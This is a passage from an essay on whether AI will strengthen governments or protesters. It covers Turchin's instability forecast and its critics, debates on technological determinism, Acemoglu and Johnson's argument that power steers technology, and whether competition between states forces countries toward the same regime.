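He was right that the technology made protest easier to organize, but governments learned to use it too. Its early users were often young critics of the government, and the police needed time to catch up. Today's evidence about AI may also mislead, in either direction, because some groups adopt it before others. Police departments have been buying facial recognition for years, while activists and local journalists have only recently had AI systems that can search thousands of pages of government accounts.

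### Turchin's forecast of unrest

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematics to study history, had more success. In 2010 he predicted that instability in the United States and Western Europe would grow over the next decade and peak around 2020. His Political Stress Indicator multiplies three quantities:

*P* = *M* × *E* × *S*,

where *M* measures how ready ordinary people are to protest, *E* how fiercely members of the elite compete with one another, and *S* how weak the state's finances are. *M* rises when wages fall behind the rest of the economy. *E* rises when there are more ambitious, educated people than good positions for them, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Because the model multiplies the three, an increase of 30% in each of them more than doubles the total.

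*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev 2020) checked the prediction against records of unrest in the United States, Britain and several other European countries, and found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply. The paper came out in August 2020, a few months before a crowd attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Donald Trump's election defeat.

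The forecast came true, but perhaps not for Turchin's reasons. In *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023), Georgescu recalculated the indicator using American census data on the number and income of elite households. The indicator climbs steeply after 2010 in Turchin's model but stays flat with the census data, because elite incomes rose enough to offset the growth in elite numbers. The result therefore depends on who counts as elite. Turchin's theory includes law graduates who cannot find good jobs, but they may not appear among the country's richest households.

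One correct prediction is also limited evidence. Suppose someone thinks the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and that unrest was 90% likely to increase if it is true and 50% likely if it is false. Seeing unrest increase should raise that person's confidence only to 64%. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, only two of 35 works on the theory, Georgescu's paper and Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment, set out to test it.

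Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, see the rise of Trump and of European populists as a gradual political shift rather than a crisis. They expect aging populations to be the main source of strain. The share of China's population aged 15 to 64 will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, leaving fewer workers to pay for pensions and health care. They forecast a fiscal crisis there, but stability in Sweden. They also point out that China's share of graduates is rising steeply, so by Turchin's reasoning it should face growing instability too, unless the government represses that instability.

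Their forecast assumes that a government's revenue depends on how many people are of working age. If AI did much of the work, a shrinking workforce would matter less, as long as the government could tax the owners of the machines. China might then avoid the fiscal crisis, and its rulers would have one less reason to worry about the public. Turchin's model could fail because automation could create millions of frustrated graduates while making the state rich, so *E* would rise as *S* fell.

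### Does technology decide?

Forecasts like these tend toward technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and people can do little to change the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the term for the belief that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle to transforming society. They find this belief among heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress in a few years, and among some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down.

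Kapoor and his coauthors expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. AI might discover a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless governments found a better way to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which describes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

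If the forecasts of slower change are right, voters and legislators will have more time to respond than the fastest forecasts imply. But slow change can still take away people's bargaining power. Some of the obstacles to rapid change are also weaker in dictatorships, where nobody has to wait for a court or a planning committee.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson question whether technology has a fixed direction. They argue that inventors and investors choose what to build, and that those choices reflect who has power. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibers from seeds, made cotton profitable across the American South. Planters used it to expand slavery, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. In Britain, the mill workers who spun the cotton were free to leave, but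 their wages hardly rose for decades. Workers gained more once they could organize and vote and new industries created tasks that machines could not do.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues make a related criticism in *How AI Fails Us*. They object to the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people, partly because it concentrates power and decision-making in an engineering elite. They would prefer AI that helps people work together and be more creative. For example, a hospital could use AI to help nurses make more diagnoses themselves, or it could use AI to employ fewer nurses.

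If workers helped to steer earlier technology because employers needed them, this argument implies that they can steer AI only while employers still need them. After full automation, the people who owned the machines or controlled the government would decide whether to change its direction.

*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also coordinate large numbers of people by simplifying information. Simplifying always leaves something out, and people fight over what gets left out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades, and the owners of grain elevators mixed good wheat with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how the system worked against them.

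The essay uses this comparison to question the idea that AI will give rulers perfect control over their governments. Local officials who now falsify statistics could learn to write documents that mislead their leaders' AI. Officials also have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. During the Depression, the American agency that created public jobs had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against reviving the economy, and more computing power would not have settled which mattered more.

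This is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could soon run a country with a few assistants and a very capable AI. It is a weaker reason to expect protests to remain effective, because a government that misunderstands its economy can still stop a crowd if its machines obey orders, and a dictatorship can be badly run for decades without falling.

Determinists can reply that competition between states leaves less room for choice than these critics suppose. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic rivalry favors societies that adopt useful technology, whatever their people would have preferred. Suppose one country automates as fast as it can and grows by 10% a year, while a rival with an equally large economy protects jobs and grows by 7%. After twenty years, the first country's economy will be 74% larger than its rival's. The rival might then abandon its policy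 or be unable to defend it.

But competition can force countries to adopt the same technology without forcing them to adopt the same regime. North and South Korea have been armed rivals since the war of 1950–1953. Both built large armies and heavy industry, and both were dictatorships for more than thirty years. South Korea then became a democracy while the threat from the North continued.

Even extreme competition does not always end democracy. During the Second World War, the British government took control of much of industry, detained some people without trial and postponed the general election due in 1940. Voters removed Winston Churchill's government in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. But that emergency had a clear end, and the government needed millions of soldiers and workers to win the war. A race to build better AI might have no agreed end, and a government could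 keep its emergency powers for as long as a rival was close behind.
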